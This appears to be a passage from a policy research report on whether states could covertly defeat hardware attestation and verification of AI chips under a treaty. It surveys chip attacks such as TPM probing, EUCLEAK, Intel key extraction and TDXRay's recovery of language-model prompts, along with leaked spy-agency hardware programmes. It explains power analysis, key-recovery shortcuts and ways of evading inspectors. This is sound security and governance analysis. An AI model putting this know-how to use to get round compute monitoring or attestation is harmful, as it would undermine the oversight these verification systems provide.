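No invasive attack on a current AI GPU or its high-bandwidth memory appears to have been published, even in 2025 or 2026. This memory is in the same package as the GPU's processor, so an attacker cannot insert an interposer under a removable module, as they can with a server's main memory. Researchers have also had little reason to try, since TEE.fail defeated GPU attestation through the host processor.

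### One person against a security chip

In February 2010, Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army computer-security specialist who ran a small consultancy, presented the best-known public case, an attack on an Infineon chip used as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores a computer's encryption keys. Robertson (2010) reports in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* that Tarnovsky dissolved the packaging, got past a protective mesh of wires and used a tiny needle to tap the unencrypted link between the processor and its memory. He could then read everything the chip stored, including its keys, without setting off the defences that disable it. A photograph in MIT Technology Review's *Hope in Hardware* (2010) shows one of his tools, a focused-ion-beam workstation.

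Wilson reported that this took about nine months, and Robertson reported six. No account gives a total cost. Ten hours of microscope time a week for nine months would cost about $137,000 at the quoted rate, but the ten hours are a guess. Tarnovsky also used up many chips and needles. He told Wilson that he had spent most of the time learning the method, and that "once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard." In the terms used earlier for DDRop, the cost of discovery (*D*) was high. The cost of each repetition (*r*) was much lower, though well above the price of an interposer.

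By Tarnovsky's account, Infineon first told him that his result was impossible. The company then told Robertson that it had known during testing that attacks of this type were possible, but that independent tests had found they required too much skill to put many users at risk. If so, Infineon and its testers knew of a weakness that the public did not. An Infineon vice-president added that the attacker gets into only one computer. That is a fair point about invasive attacks in general, and it would also apply under a treaty whose verifier keeps a register of chips.

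It is hard to know how far the result applies to server processors. Tarnovsky (2010), in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, counted features below 220 nanometres as small. AMD's newest server processors use manufacturing processes marketed as 4 nanometres or less. These labels no longer measure any particular feature, but the wires are far finer and more numerous than the ones he probed. But much of a security chip's design is meant to resist this kind of attack, while server processors are designed mainly for other purposes.

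### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab found a weakness in a later generation of Infineon chips without opening a chip package. His attack, described in *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), uses a small probe to record a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signs a message. To sign, the chip must invert a fresh secret number *k*, the same quantity that TEE.fail recovers from memory traffic. The time Infineon's software took to do this varied slightly with the value it was inverting. The software disguised *k* by multiplying it by a random number, but that number was short enough for Roche to find by trial and error. An attacker who knows *k* can compute the private key with the same algebra as before.

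Roche demonstrated the attack on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. An attacker needs the device for a few minutes, has to open its plastic case, and then needs about 24 hours of computing. The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche also used a €30,000 oscilloscope on the YubiKey but was confident that the cheaper oscilloscope in the €10,000 setup would have been enough.

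The flaw had gone unnoticed for about 14 years, during which the chips and their software passed about 80 certification evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the current guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, allows about three person-months for testing a new chip and one to three for a product built on a certified one. At one to three person-months each, the 80 evaluations would total roughly 7 to 20 person-years, though many were renewals and may have taken less. Even so, the evaluators had access to the source code, while Roche had to work out the algorithm from the chip's emissions.

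Evaluators probably missed it partly because they mostly test for known kinds of attack. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this type on the inversion method Infineon used, and he quotes a 2020 paper that described the method as safe as far as anyone knew. A certificate is good evidence that a chip resists known attacks, but weaker evidence that it resists an organisation that does original research. An agency that found this flaw in 2012 could have exploited it for over a decade, although there is no sign that one did.

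The project also nearly produced no paper. Roche began at the start of 2022, paused until spring 2023, reached a negative result and closed the project that summer, seemingly for good. He reopened it in early 2024 and had a working attack by 21 March. If he had left it closed, the flaw would have stayed out of the published set *P*, and there would be no published record of his attempt.

### Intel's root keys

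Positive Technologies, a Russian security firm under US sanctions, spent years studying the root secrets in Intel chips. Each chip stores its own root secrets in fuses, but all chips of a generation share the key that encrypts them, called the fuse encryption key. The researchers first used a flaw in the debugging circuits to obtain the encrypted secrets. The method disturbs the chip's voltage using the chip's own regulator, so it doesn't require external instruments or opening the chip's package.

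A second flaw exposed the fuse encryption key. It let the researchers overwrite the key one byte at a time and check the effect of each guess. A 16-byte key has 2^128 possible values, far too many to search, but guessing each byte separately takes at most

16 × 256 = 4,096

attempts. Positive Technologies published the keys for two generations of low-power processors, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. Nobody has to repeat that work. A laboratory that reads the fuses of another chip from either generation under a microscope could now decrypt what it finds.

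In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted a root key of Intel's SGX. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* described the work as several years of tinkering. Intel (2024) replied that the researchers had used old flaws in machines that lacked current fixes or the recommended settings, that only Gemini Lake and its refresh were both vulnerable and equipped with SGX, and that TDX was unaffected. It added that the extracted key was itself still encrypted and would compromise only one system. The fuse encryption keys that Positive Technologies published belong to a separate part of the chip, the management engine, so they do not show whether anyone could decrypt the SGX key.

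The attack needs missing fixes and wrong settings, but that would be little reassurance if the host controlled the firmware. It also works only on particular platforms, which is more reassuring because AI data centres do not run on Gemini Lake. The case therefore does not raise *P* for current servers, but it gives an idea of what a few persistent people can do against secrets that Intel designed never to leave the chip.

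Positive Technologies also describes a debugging module that Intel leaves out of production firmware. The firm never saw the module, but it infers from the surrounding code that Intel's engineers could use it to extract the root secrets of any platform released up to then. If the inference is right and current chips have something similar, the United States might obtain by legal order secrets that other states would need years of laboratory work to extract.

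### How evaluators score an attack

Evaluators under Common Criteria, the international scheme behind the certificates on Infineon's chips, score the difficulty of an attack, which they call attack potential. For smartcards, they add up points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment and any special test samples. Under ENISA's guidance, they score each factor twice, once for identification (inventing and demonstrating the attack) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another chip from written instructions). This is close to the distinction between *D* and *r*.

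Thiebeauld (2015) scores the theft of an encryption key by statistical analysis. Identification requires less than a month (3 points), an expert (5), critical inside knowledge (6), fewer than ten samples (0) and specialised equipment (3), for 17 points. Exploitation requires less than a day (3), a proficient operator (2), public knowledge (0), fewer than ten samples (0) and specialised equipment (4), for 9 points. The total is 26.

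A product's rating depends on the easiest attack that works against it. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, a product gets no rating if that attack scores 15 points or fewer. A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high.

The table applies the same point values to TEE.fail and to Tarnovsky's attack. The scores are estimates, which assume that TEE.fail took more than a month to develop and takes less than a day to repeat, and that repeating Tarnovsky's attack takes between a week and a month. TEE.fail's equipment counts as specialised, although CyberInsider reports that its builders used second-hand parts.

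| Factor | TEE.fail, identification | TEE.fail, exploitation | Tarnovsky, identification | Tarnovsky, exploitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 5 | at least 2 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | at least 0 | at least 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | at least 3 | at least 4 |
| Subtotal | 13 | 9 | at least 13 | at least 12 |

TEE.fail scores 22 and Tarnovsky's attack at least 25. An evaluator would probably add points to Tarnovsky's score for the ion beam, the ruined chips and the expert needed to repeat the work, which could take it past 31. The scale is meant for smartcards and similar devices, not server processors, but the comparison is still useful. On this scale, a TEE that TEE.fail can break reaches only the enhanced-basic band, well short of what certifiers require of the most secure chips.

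The scale measures skill and equipment reasonably well but barely distinguishes a attack that took months from one that took years. Any identification phase longer than a month scores 5, or 6 in exceptional cases where the evaluator can justify an estimate above four months. Tarnovsky's six or nine months, Roche's two years and Ermolov's several years would all score within a point of each other. ENISA notes that an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, but a state can spend ten years. The scale also has no factor for the risk of getting caught, so it can't help assess claim C, that a state can defeat a whole verification system undetected.

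ENISA's treatment of shared secrets matters more for a treaty. If identification exposes a master key common to all products, exploitation generally adds no points, because the instructions can include the key. A stolen attestation key works much like a master key if the verifier keeps no register of chips. TEE.fail's score would then fall from 22 to 13, which is too low for any rating.

### Why a working attack may stay unpublished

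Bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, usually cover only attacks that the vendor has promised to protect against, so someone who breaks a TEE with an interposer cannot count on payment. This discourages freelancers more than academics, who need publications more than bounties. The TEE.fail team, for example, still reported its attack to AMD.

Confidentiality probably hides more attacks. The people with the most practice at opening chips work for chipmakers and licensed evaluation laboratories. *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* (Merle) describes the industry group behind the smartcard scale as an informal gathering of hardware and card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. An evaluator who breaks a product reports the details to its developer and the certification body, normally under non-disclosure agreements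 that prevent them from being shared further. Security firms can also receive requests to reproduce published attacks. NCC Group received one for EUCLEAK in late 2024, and *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) described it about a year later. Intelligence agencies hire from the same small pool, and their staff cannot publish what they find.

Small firms may also avoid sensitive targets. Roche suspected that EUCLEAK might affect electronic passports but did not test any. He said that attacking products critical to governments, even as a demonstration, is complicated for a company like his. A foreign intelligence service would have an incentive to attack those products.

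Researchers also tend to stop once they have shown that an attack works, since conferences reward novelty more than reliability. Roche estimated that more engineering would cut his 24 hours of computing to less than one hour, but he didn't do that work. Positive Technologies found an earlier route to Intel's fuse secrets that depended on winning a race condition during startup. It proved unstable, so the team moved on to an easier flaw without finishing a working demonstration of the first. A state that wanted to use an attack for years would have good reason to do the remaining engineering, and might end up with a dependable version of an attack that looks impractical in the literature.

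Some attacks are only waiting for publication, because researchers hold back the details under an embargo while the vendor prepares a fix.

| Attack | Vendor informed | Public disclosure | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUCLEAK | 19 April 2024 | 3 September 2024 | 137 days |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Staleus | September 2025 | August 2026 at the latest | Up to 11 months |
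| TDXRay | November 2025 | 2 April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Mior | By 12 August 2026 | September 2026 | At least 20 days |

The dates for Fabricked come from Tom's Hardware. Schlüter and Shinde told AMD about Staleus in September 2025 and presented it at a conference the following August, though details may have come out sooner. For Mior, the only firm starting point for measuring the delay is AMD's first fix, dated 12 August 2026. AMD must have known of the attack before it wrote the fix, so the real delay was longer than 20 days.

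TDXRay is an attack on Intel's TDX in which the host watches how a protected virtual machine uses the processor's caches. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used it to reconstruct users' prompts to a language model by following the model's software as it looked up each word (*TDXRay*, 2026). The attack uses only software and worked on three generations of Xeon processors. A host could use it to read a foreign inspector's secret test questions, though it does not forge attestations. Intel published a notice, *TDXRay* (2026), on 2 April, advising programmers to write software whose memory accesses do not depend on secrets.

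Because of these delays, *P* trails university research by about half a year. On 30 November 2025, Fabricked, Staleus and TDXRay all worked and none was public. A rough calculation gives a similar number of unpublished attacks for 2026. If researchers publish about eight attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs in a year and each is held back for six months, about four (8 × 0.5) are under embargo at any moment.

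Some companies and governments learn of attacks during the embargo. Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and six other American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Roche wrote to Infineon and to the French and German cybersecurity agencies on the same day, and discussed the technical details with both agencies before publication. This is responsible, and the agencies need the information to protect their own systems. But it also means that a few governments can learn of working attacks months before the public does, without doing any research. Disclosure alone may therefore make claim B, that a state holds at least one unpublished attack on current TEEs, true of those governments for part of every year.

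### Why famous products get more attention

Academic incentives also draw researchers towards well-known products from Intel and AMD. Breaking one builds a researcher's reputation, so these products attract far more scrutiny than obscure ones. AMD's SEV-SNP is the clearest example. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) leaked encryption keys and passwords from protected virtual machines by getting the processor to re-encrypt the machines' data at chosen places in memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) broke all of SEV-SNP's guarantees on every processor generation that supports it. *Fabricked*, *BREAKFAST*, *Staleus*, *Mior* and *Skyfall* followed in 2026.

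Seven attacks in about a year could mean that academics are finding the easy flaws and leaving fewer for states to keep to themselves, or that many flaws remain to be found. Giersfeld and colleagues trace two of the attacks, BREAKFAST and Fabricked, to the same weakness, which lets an untrusted hypervisor reconfigure the connections inside the processor. If AMD fixes that whole class of flaw, the pace of new attacks may drop sharply.

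Companies that depend on TEEs also look for flaws, sometimes with better access than universities have. Google's *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) drew on source code and documentation supplied by Intel. It describes five vulnerabilities, one of which let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely. Intel had fixed all five by the time of publication, so any state that had been relying on one of them could no longer use it on patched machines. The review also suggests how much outsiders miss without the source code, which a state might steal or compel a vendor to hand over.

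The public record is therefore probably most complete for software attacks on Intel and AMD processors and least complete for attacks that involve opening the chip package, particularly on GPUs. Better treaty hardware would make these less documented attacks more important. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose AI chips with a dedicated monitoring processor inside an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. The design is meant to stop non-invasive attacks, because those scale easily, and to make invasive ones detectable or self-defeating. If it worked, interposers and hypervisor attacks would be useless, and a cheating state would have to rely on laboratory work that universities seldom do on such chips.

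## Leaked and official documents on state hardware programmes

By 2010 the CIA was sponsoring the kind of laboratory work on chips that universities seldom do. The evidence comes mostly from files that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave to journalists in 2013. An official history, a sanctions notice and news reports provide some evidence about other countries and later years.

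A budget request shows that an agency wanted a capability, and a conference abstract shows that somebody worked on one. Evidence that a capability worked is rarer and often comes from people who found a device in their own equipment.

| Programme | Period | Aim | Attempt | Documented success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIA-sponsored work on Apple processors | 2011–2012 | Extract a key shared by all chips of one model | Power and radio measurements; taking the chip apart | None |
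| CIA-sponsored work on TPMs | 2010 | Extract private keys and hide altered firmware | Power and radio measurements on chips from five makers | Presenters reported results; no record of use |
| NSA's SIGINT Enabling Project | Fiscal years 2011–2013 | Make commercial products exploitable | Partnerships and contracts with industry | Editors removed the examples |
| NSA's ANT catalogue | Published in 2013 | Keep access to computers and networks | Implants for named products | Some items listed as ready to deliver |
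| Soviet typewriter bugs | 1976–1984 | Read US embassy documents | 16 altered typewriters | Yes, the NSA found them |
| Crypto AG | 1970–2018 | Read foreign governments' messages | Secret ownership of the manufacturer | Yes, by the CIA's own account |
| Positive Technologies | Sanctions in 2021 | Support Russian intelligence (alleged) | Hacking tools (alleged) | None involving hardware |
| Trackers in AI server shipments | Reported in 2025 | Catch smugglers | Trackers in packaging and servers | One source saw images of resellers removing trackers |

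### The CIA's Jamboree

From 2006 the CIA held a yearly conference called the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree. A trusted computing base is the set of components on which a computer's security depends. According to *TCB Jamboree*, an internal wiki page put online by the American Civil Liberties Union, the conference brought together CIA analysts and research contractors. In past years the CIA had also invited the NSA, which had a matching programme. Both agencies therefore had people working on trusted computing well before Intel sold its first processors with SGX in 2015.

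The CIA's *TCB Jamboree 2012 Invitation* asked for talks that would help developers "circumvent or exploit new security capabilities". It said that the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the key-storing chip that Tarnovsky took apart, posed "both threats and opportunities".

The Intercept (2015) revealed the conference and reported that researchers from Sandia National Laboratories had presented work there on Apple's chips. The A4 processor in the iPhone 4 has two encryption keys built into its silicon. One is unique to each device, and Apple keeps no copy. The other, the group key, is the same in every device with that processor, and Apple uses it to encrypt system software. The researchers wanted the group key because it would let analysts decrypt the software that starts the phone and search it for flaws.

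The researchers explained their motive in 2011, writing that the intelligence community was "highly dependent on a very small number of security flaws". Many of the flaws were already public, and Apple eventually fixed them. This is some evidence against the idea that agencies always have many secret attacks in reserve, at least on iPhones at that time. However, the researchers were promoting a new method, which gave them a reason to make the existing ones sound inadequate.

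#### Measuring the A4's power use

One of the two talks in March 2011 proposed using differential power analysis, a publicly known method, to get the group key without damaging the chip. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) explains that a circuit's power consumption varies with the activity of its transistors, so power measurements contain information about the data being processed.

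The analyst records the chip's power use during many encryptions. For each guess *g* at one byte of the key, the analyst predicts a single bit that the chip would handle in each encryption if the guess were right. The recordings then go into two groups according to that bit, and the analyst compares their averages at each moment *t*:

*D*(*g*, *t*) = (average power when the bit is 1) − (average power when the bit is 0).

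A wrong guess sorts the recordings almost at random, so the difference stays close to zero, while the right guess produces a spike when the chip handles the bit. The analyst can test each byte separately, so a 16-byte key takes only 4,096 guesses, as it did with Intel's fuse encryption key.

Kocher and colleagues published their introduction to differential power analysis on 3 March 2011, twelve days before the Jamboree talk, and the technique dates from the late 1990s. The CIA's researchers added the engineering for a specific phone. According to the ACLU's copy of *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor*, they had built a set-up inside an iPhone 4 that allowed measurements while the phone kept working, and had studied the chip's electromagnetic emissions during encryption. They promised to discuss their progress "in attempting to extract" the key, but did not report having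 extracted it.

#### Taking the A4 apart

The other talk, *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor*, concerned an invasive attack at an earlier stage of development. In the ACLU's copy, the presenters were still trying to locate the key on the chip. Outside reverse-engineering reports had concluded that Samsung made the A4, so the presenters reasoned that Apple might have used Samsung's electronic fuses to store the key. They planned to compare the A4 with known Samsung chips. The approach resembles the microscope reading of Intel's fuses that Positive Technologies considered feasible.

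In 2012, Sandia researchers gave a talk on the next processor, the A5. The programme contained no abstract, only a CIA contact to reach by secure phone or email. The result may have been too sensitive to describe, but the presenters may equally have had little to report. The Intercept found nothing in the documents about whether the work on Apple's encryption had succeeded or been used in operations.

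Even a documented success would not have been enough to forge an attestation. The group key lets an attacker read software, which makes flaws easier to find, as Skyfall's recovery of AMD's decrypted updates might. To impersonate a particular server, a treaty cheat would want a key like Apple's device key. The methods in both talks could in principle be used against that key too, but the abstracts describe no attempt to do so.

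Academics were slow to study the same area. In *Side Channel Attacks on Real-World Devices*, a thesis on iPhones, Haas writes that, with rare exceptions, the literature had not explored attacks of this type on Apple's mobile devices. Haas points to the cost of reverse engineering and the secrecy of iPhone researchers.

### An unpublished attack on TPMs

A talk at the March 2010 Jamboree is more relevant to the treaty problem. Its abstract, in The Intercept's *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015), describes attacks on RSA, a common public-key cryptography system, in TPMs from five manufacturers. The presenters had used several publicly known methods, and they also promised results for "an entirely new unpublished attack" that would yield private-key information from a single recording.

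The new attack applied to chips that speed up RSA with a shortcut called the Chinese remainder theorem. An RSA public key includes a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. A chip using the shortcut does its private calculation modulo *p* and modulo *q* separately and then combines the answers. This is faster, but it means that the chip handles the secret primes directly. Anyone who learns *p* can compute

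*q* = *N*/*p*

and then the private key. The abstract does not explain how the recording revealed the secret.

A TPM can seal data, releasing it only if measurements of the computer's startup software match the expected ones. The presenters wrote that with the private key they could change the expected values. They applied this to BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, so that software would not detect changes to the BIOS. A host trying to pass off altered software as approved would want a similar result.

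This is the clearest documentary evidence for anything like claim B, that a state holds at least one unpublished attack, though it concerns TPMs and not server TEEs. It also fits claim A, since most of the methods in the talk came from the public literature. The secret method may not have put the agencies far ahead, because Tarnovsky had shown the month before that someone who opened a TPM could extract its keys. The Jamboree researchers' method was more convenient, since they could pick up the chip's emissions while it sat on the motherboard, which leaves far less damage than dissolving the package.

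The Intercept took the abstract to mean that the researchers could extract BitLocker's keys and decrypt a computer's data. Schneier (2015), in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, considered the source much less definitive. Power analysis works only while the chip is running with the key inside, so Schneier did not conclude that the NSA could decrypt any BitLocker drive it obtained. This limit helps protect a laptop stolen while switched off, but a treaty host would have the chip running and could measure it for months.

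Another talk, in 2012, described a modified version of Xcode, the tool that developers use to build Apple software. Apps built with it could contain a backdoor. The Intercept noted that it was unclear how an agency would get developers to use the modified version. A treaty that relied on agreed software could face the same kind of attack. If both sides approved the source code but one side had corrupted the tool that compiled it, the TEE would correctly attest to the corrupted program. To detect this, the verifier would need to build the program independently and compare the results.

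### Budgets for breaking commercial products

The Jamboree was a small part of a larger effort. A US intelligence project called Analysis of Target Systems developed prototype methods for exploiting new communications technologies and defeating commercial security products. The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) lists funding of $39.4 million for fiscal year 2011 and $35.1 million for 2012, and a request for $34.3 million for 2013. The project had about 200 civilian staff and was to develop new capabilities against 50 commercial security products by the end of 2013.

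If the whole 2013 request had gone on those 50 products, the average would have been $686,000 per product. The true figure must have been lower, because the project also covered other work, such as attacks on mobile and multimedia systems. Even so, it is in the same range as the $300,000 assumed for discovering DDRop. An agency was evidently willing to fund dozens of projects on that scale. The document does not show how many succeeded, and the target of 50 was partly meant to justify the budget request.

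The NSA's SIGINT Enabling Project was several times larger. SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications and other signals. The NSA's *Computer Network Operations SIGINT Enabling* (2013) lists $298.6 million spent in fiscal year 2011, $275.4 million received for 2012 and $254.9 million requested for 2013. The project worked with US and foreign technology companies, openly or covertly, to get them to design products that the NSA could exploit. Everyone else, including rival intelligence services, was supposed to find the products as secure as before.

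Contract services made up about $215 million of the 2013 request, or 84%, and equipment about $18 million. The programme therefore consisted mainly of contracts and partnerships, with little laboratory spending. The NSA presented it as a way to cope with the rising cost and difficulty of finding flaws in well-defended products. The agency evidently found it cheaper, in some cases, to influence a product's design than to break the finished product.

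One of the listed activities was to "exploit foreign trusted computing platforms and technologies". This is the closest item to a TEE programme in these budgets, but it does not specify a platform or include any results.

For 2013, the project also planned to complete its "enabling" of certain commercial encryption chips used in virtual private networks and in devices that encrypt web traffic. Newspapers removed the description of the chips when they published the document in 2013. The Intercept's *A Redaction Re-Visited* (2016) restored it as "the two leading encryption chips", which still does not identify the makers. The cryptographer Matthew Green declined to guess who they were. The New York Times had explained that the NSA could reach its goal either through backdoors inserted with the manufacturers' help or through a flaw in a chip's design. A rival state could hope to find the design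 flaw too, but would have more trouble getting the manufacturer's help.

The published text contains no confirmed break of a named chip, partly because the editors removed descriptions of actual examples, according to an archive record of the NSA document. The wider programme, codenamed Bullrun, clearly had successes. ProPublica's *Revealed* reported that the NSA had cracked or circumvented much of the encryption that protected everyday internet traffic. But those successes include many methods other than attacks on chips, and they don't show whether either of the two chips was broken.

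SIGINT Enabling is a funded precedent for the compelled-vendor problem that a treaty would face. A Chinese verifier would have good reason to ask whether a similar arrangement covers American TEEs, though there is no evidence that one does.

### Implants in servers and network equipment

An implant is hardware or firmware secretly added to a device to spy on or control it. In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published a catalogue of about 50 pages from ANT, an NSA division that supplied implants to other parts of the agency. Infowarrior's *ANT*, a repost of the magazine's English article, gives prices from $0 to $250,000.

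Several of the products were for servers. The NSA (2013) describes IRONCHEF, which worked on one model of HP's ProLiant server once a hardware implant was in place. The implant communicated over a simple two-wire connection of the kind servers use for internal management. If someone removed the NSA's spying software, IRONCHEF let the agency find out why and reinstall it remotely. The entry lists IRONCHEF as ready for immediate delivery at a unit cost of $0.

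The Register (2013) describes GODSURGE, which attached to a debugging port on Dell's PowerEdge servers and gave full access to the machine. It used off-the-shelf components so that nobody who found it could trace it directly to the NSA. Positive Technologies also used debugging circuits in its work on Intel's keys. Engineers need these circuits to test products, and the circuits are powerful because they bypass the normal controls.

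COTTONMOUTH-I looked like an ordinary USB plug but contained a radio that could link an isolated computer to an outside network. The Daily Dot reported a price of more than $1 million for a pack of 50, or over $20,000 each. The parts for one DDRop interposer cost less than a hundredth of that unit price. The devices do different jobs, but some of the gap probably reflects the cost of making hardware small, reliable and hard to notice. Academic teams can leave wires hanging out of an open server because nobody is searching for them. A state that was cheating on a treaty and expected inspections would also have to pay for concealment.

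The catalogue's prices are a poor guide to the full cost of an attack. The NSA may have charged its own staff nothing for IRONCHEF, but developing and installing it plainly cost money. Techdirt's *Leaked Documents Show NSA Compromising Computer Hardware And Communication Technology* suggests that the internal catalogue might have listed prices because other agencies were also customers.

The NSA installed IRONCHEF through interdiction, which means intercepting equipment in transit and tampering with it before delivery. The catalogue also includes FEEDTROUGH, a software technique for keeping spyware on Juniper's NetScreen firewalls, and Techdirt describes other ANT products for professional internet routers. Many ANT products could be installed over the internet, so an entry for a router or firewall doesn't prove that anyone intercepted a shipment.

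IRONCHEF's listed status is good evidence that the NSA had it in working form, though it doesn't show how often the agency used it. The NSA needed these implants to get inside other people's machines and stay there unnoticed, whereas a treaty host already has its own servers. Interdiction could still help the host if the verifier ships in monitoring equipment, which would have to pass through the host's ports and customs.

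### Gunman: typewriters that passed through Soviet customs

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an official NSA history, describes 16 IBM Selectric typewriters that the Soviets had bugged, 13 at the US embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. The first reached Moscow in 1976, and the last arrived in January 1984. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while the typewriters were with customs. A skilled technician could have done it in half an hour.

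A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. Small metal arms control the ball, and they move in a different pattern for each character. The Soviets replaced six of the arms with non-magnetic ones with strong magnets in their tips. Sensors inside a hollowed-out metal bar detected the magnets' movement, and a circuit turned each keystroke into a four-bit code. After eight characters, the bug sent the codes to a nearby listening post in a short radio burst.

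Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so several characters had to share a code. NSA analysts worked out how the Soviets could have used the probabilities of letters and words to recover the text. Some keystrokes, such as the space and the hyphen, did not register.

The bugs went undetected for about eight years, although US teams regularly inspected the embassy. Maneki attributes this partly to old American equipment and partly to Soviet knowledge of how the inspectors worked. The bugs transmitted close to the frequencies of local television stations, which hid the signal. They filtered out the electrical response that one type of American detector was built to detect, and the Soviets could switch them off by remote control when inspectors arrived. In 1978 a technician examined typewriters but x-rayed only the parts connected with electrical power, assuming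 any change would be there, while the bugs at that time ran on batteries.

The search that finally succeeded began in 1983, when another country told the United States that it had found a bug in its own embassy. The NSA then replaced about ten tons of equipment in Moscow, brought the old machines home and compared x-rays of them with x-rays of known good models. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, a discovery the technician later attributed to luck.

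Spot checks might well have missed the bugs even with the right method. Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment from Moscow were bugged. If inspectors had picked five at random and examined them perfectly, they would have had about a 46% chance of missing every bug.

Gunman is the strongest evidence of success among these cases, because the NSA had the devices and took them apart. The circuits included a type of memory that NSA engineers had never seen. The value of the intelligence is less certain. Maneki calls the bugs a lucrative source, but the FBI could not establish who had used the typewriters or where, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

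The case also supports claim C, that a state can defeat a verification system without getting caught, better than any attack paper does. The Soviets studied American inspection methods and designed hardware that passed them for years. But the Americans were guarding an ordinary office. A treaty could use stronger precautions from the start, such as those the NSA used for the replacement equipment. The NSA recorded the inside of each machine, sealed the machines in bags that the Soviets could not copy, and closed the crates with microscopically marked staples. As far as the NSA could tell, nobody interfered with that shipment.

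### Crypto AG

A state that owns the manufacturer needs neither interdiction nor laboratory work. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, citing an internal CIA history, reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies rigged many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. Germany left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

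The operation's success is well documented, because the people who ran it described it in their own records. It is weak evidence of skill in breaking chips, since the agencies had chosen the flaws themselves. For treaties, it matters more as a precedent for agencies controlling a vendor. For decades, customers could test a machine and find that it worked as advertised, but those tests could not show them who owned the company or what its designers had weakened.

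### Russia and China

Evidence on Russian hardware work since the Cold War is much thinner. Positive Technologies, the firm that published two of Intel's fuse encryption keys, is the most suggestive case. The United States sanctioned it on 15 April 2021. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) states that the firm supported Russian government clients, including the Federal Security Service (FSB), and alleges that the FSB and Russian military intelligence recruited at its large conferences. The notice contains no allegation about hardware.

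Zetter's article on Positive Technologies, a sanctioned firm that had been part of Microsoft's early access programme for software flaws, brings together more detailed accusations that it helped Russian intelligence. MIT Technology Review had reported US intelligence assessments that the firm supplied Russian spies with hacking tools and ran operations. The tools included some for intercepting calls through SS7, a system that telephone networks use to route them. A report from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, described similar work by a company it called ENFER, which allegedly acted under direct orders from the FSB and threats against employees' families. A source told Zetter that it would not be incorrect to identify ENFER as Positive Technologies.

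The company denied the US accusations as groundless. The evidence for them is mostly anonymous or secret, and recruiting at a conference proves little by itself. Zetter notes that US agencies regularly recruit at DefCon, the American hacker conference. But the firm has shown unusual skill with Intel's chips, and if the allegations about its other work are true, the FSB could ask people with that skill for help. No document shows that the FSB did, and the firm published at least some of its best hardware results when it could have kept them secret.

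The sanctions do not seem to have isolated the company. CNA (2025), a US research organisation, reports that in-person attendance at the company's main conference rose from 10,000 in 2022 to 55,000 in 2023. The 2021 sanctions also targeted a state research institute for "specialized security computing devices and automation". The Treasury said the institute had done research and development for the cyber operations of Russia's foreign intelligence service, but did not say whether any of that work involved chips.

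For China, nothing comparable to the Snowden files has become public. Reports of Chinese operations mainly concern software, and one of them involves a possible leak of attack code before public disclosure. On 23 February 2021 Microsoft gave security partners sample attack code for flaws in its Exchange email servers. Tools that resembled this code appeared in attacks from about 28 February, and Microsoft released its fixes on 2 March. Zetter reports that hackers linked to China had been exploiting the flaws and that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the code. Microsoft had not confirmed a leak. If there was one, it gave the attackers only a few days before the fixes. Attacks that university researchers develop against TEEs often stay under embargo for months, so attackers could use leaked details for much longer.

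Commenting on the Apple research, Christopher Soghoian of the ACLU argued that Chinese, Russian and Israeli researchers could quite likely find the same flaws as US-funded ones. That is a reasonable inference about states with strong chip engineers, but it isn't evidence of a programme. The lack of Chinese documents should not lower estimates of Chinese capability by much, because no leak has occurred that would have revealed a programme, whether strong or weak.

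### Trackers in AI server shipments

Governments still open other people's servers, some of which now contain AI chips. In August 2025 Reuters' *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in shipments they suspected smugglers would divert. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice. Five others in the supply chain knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips.

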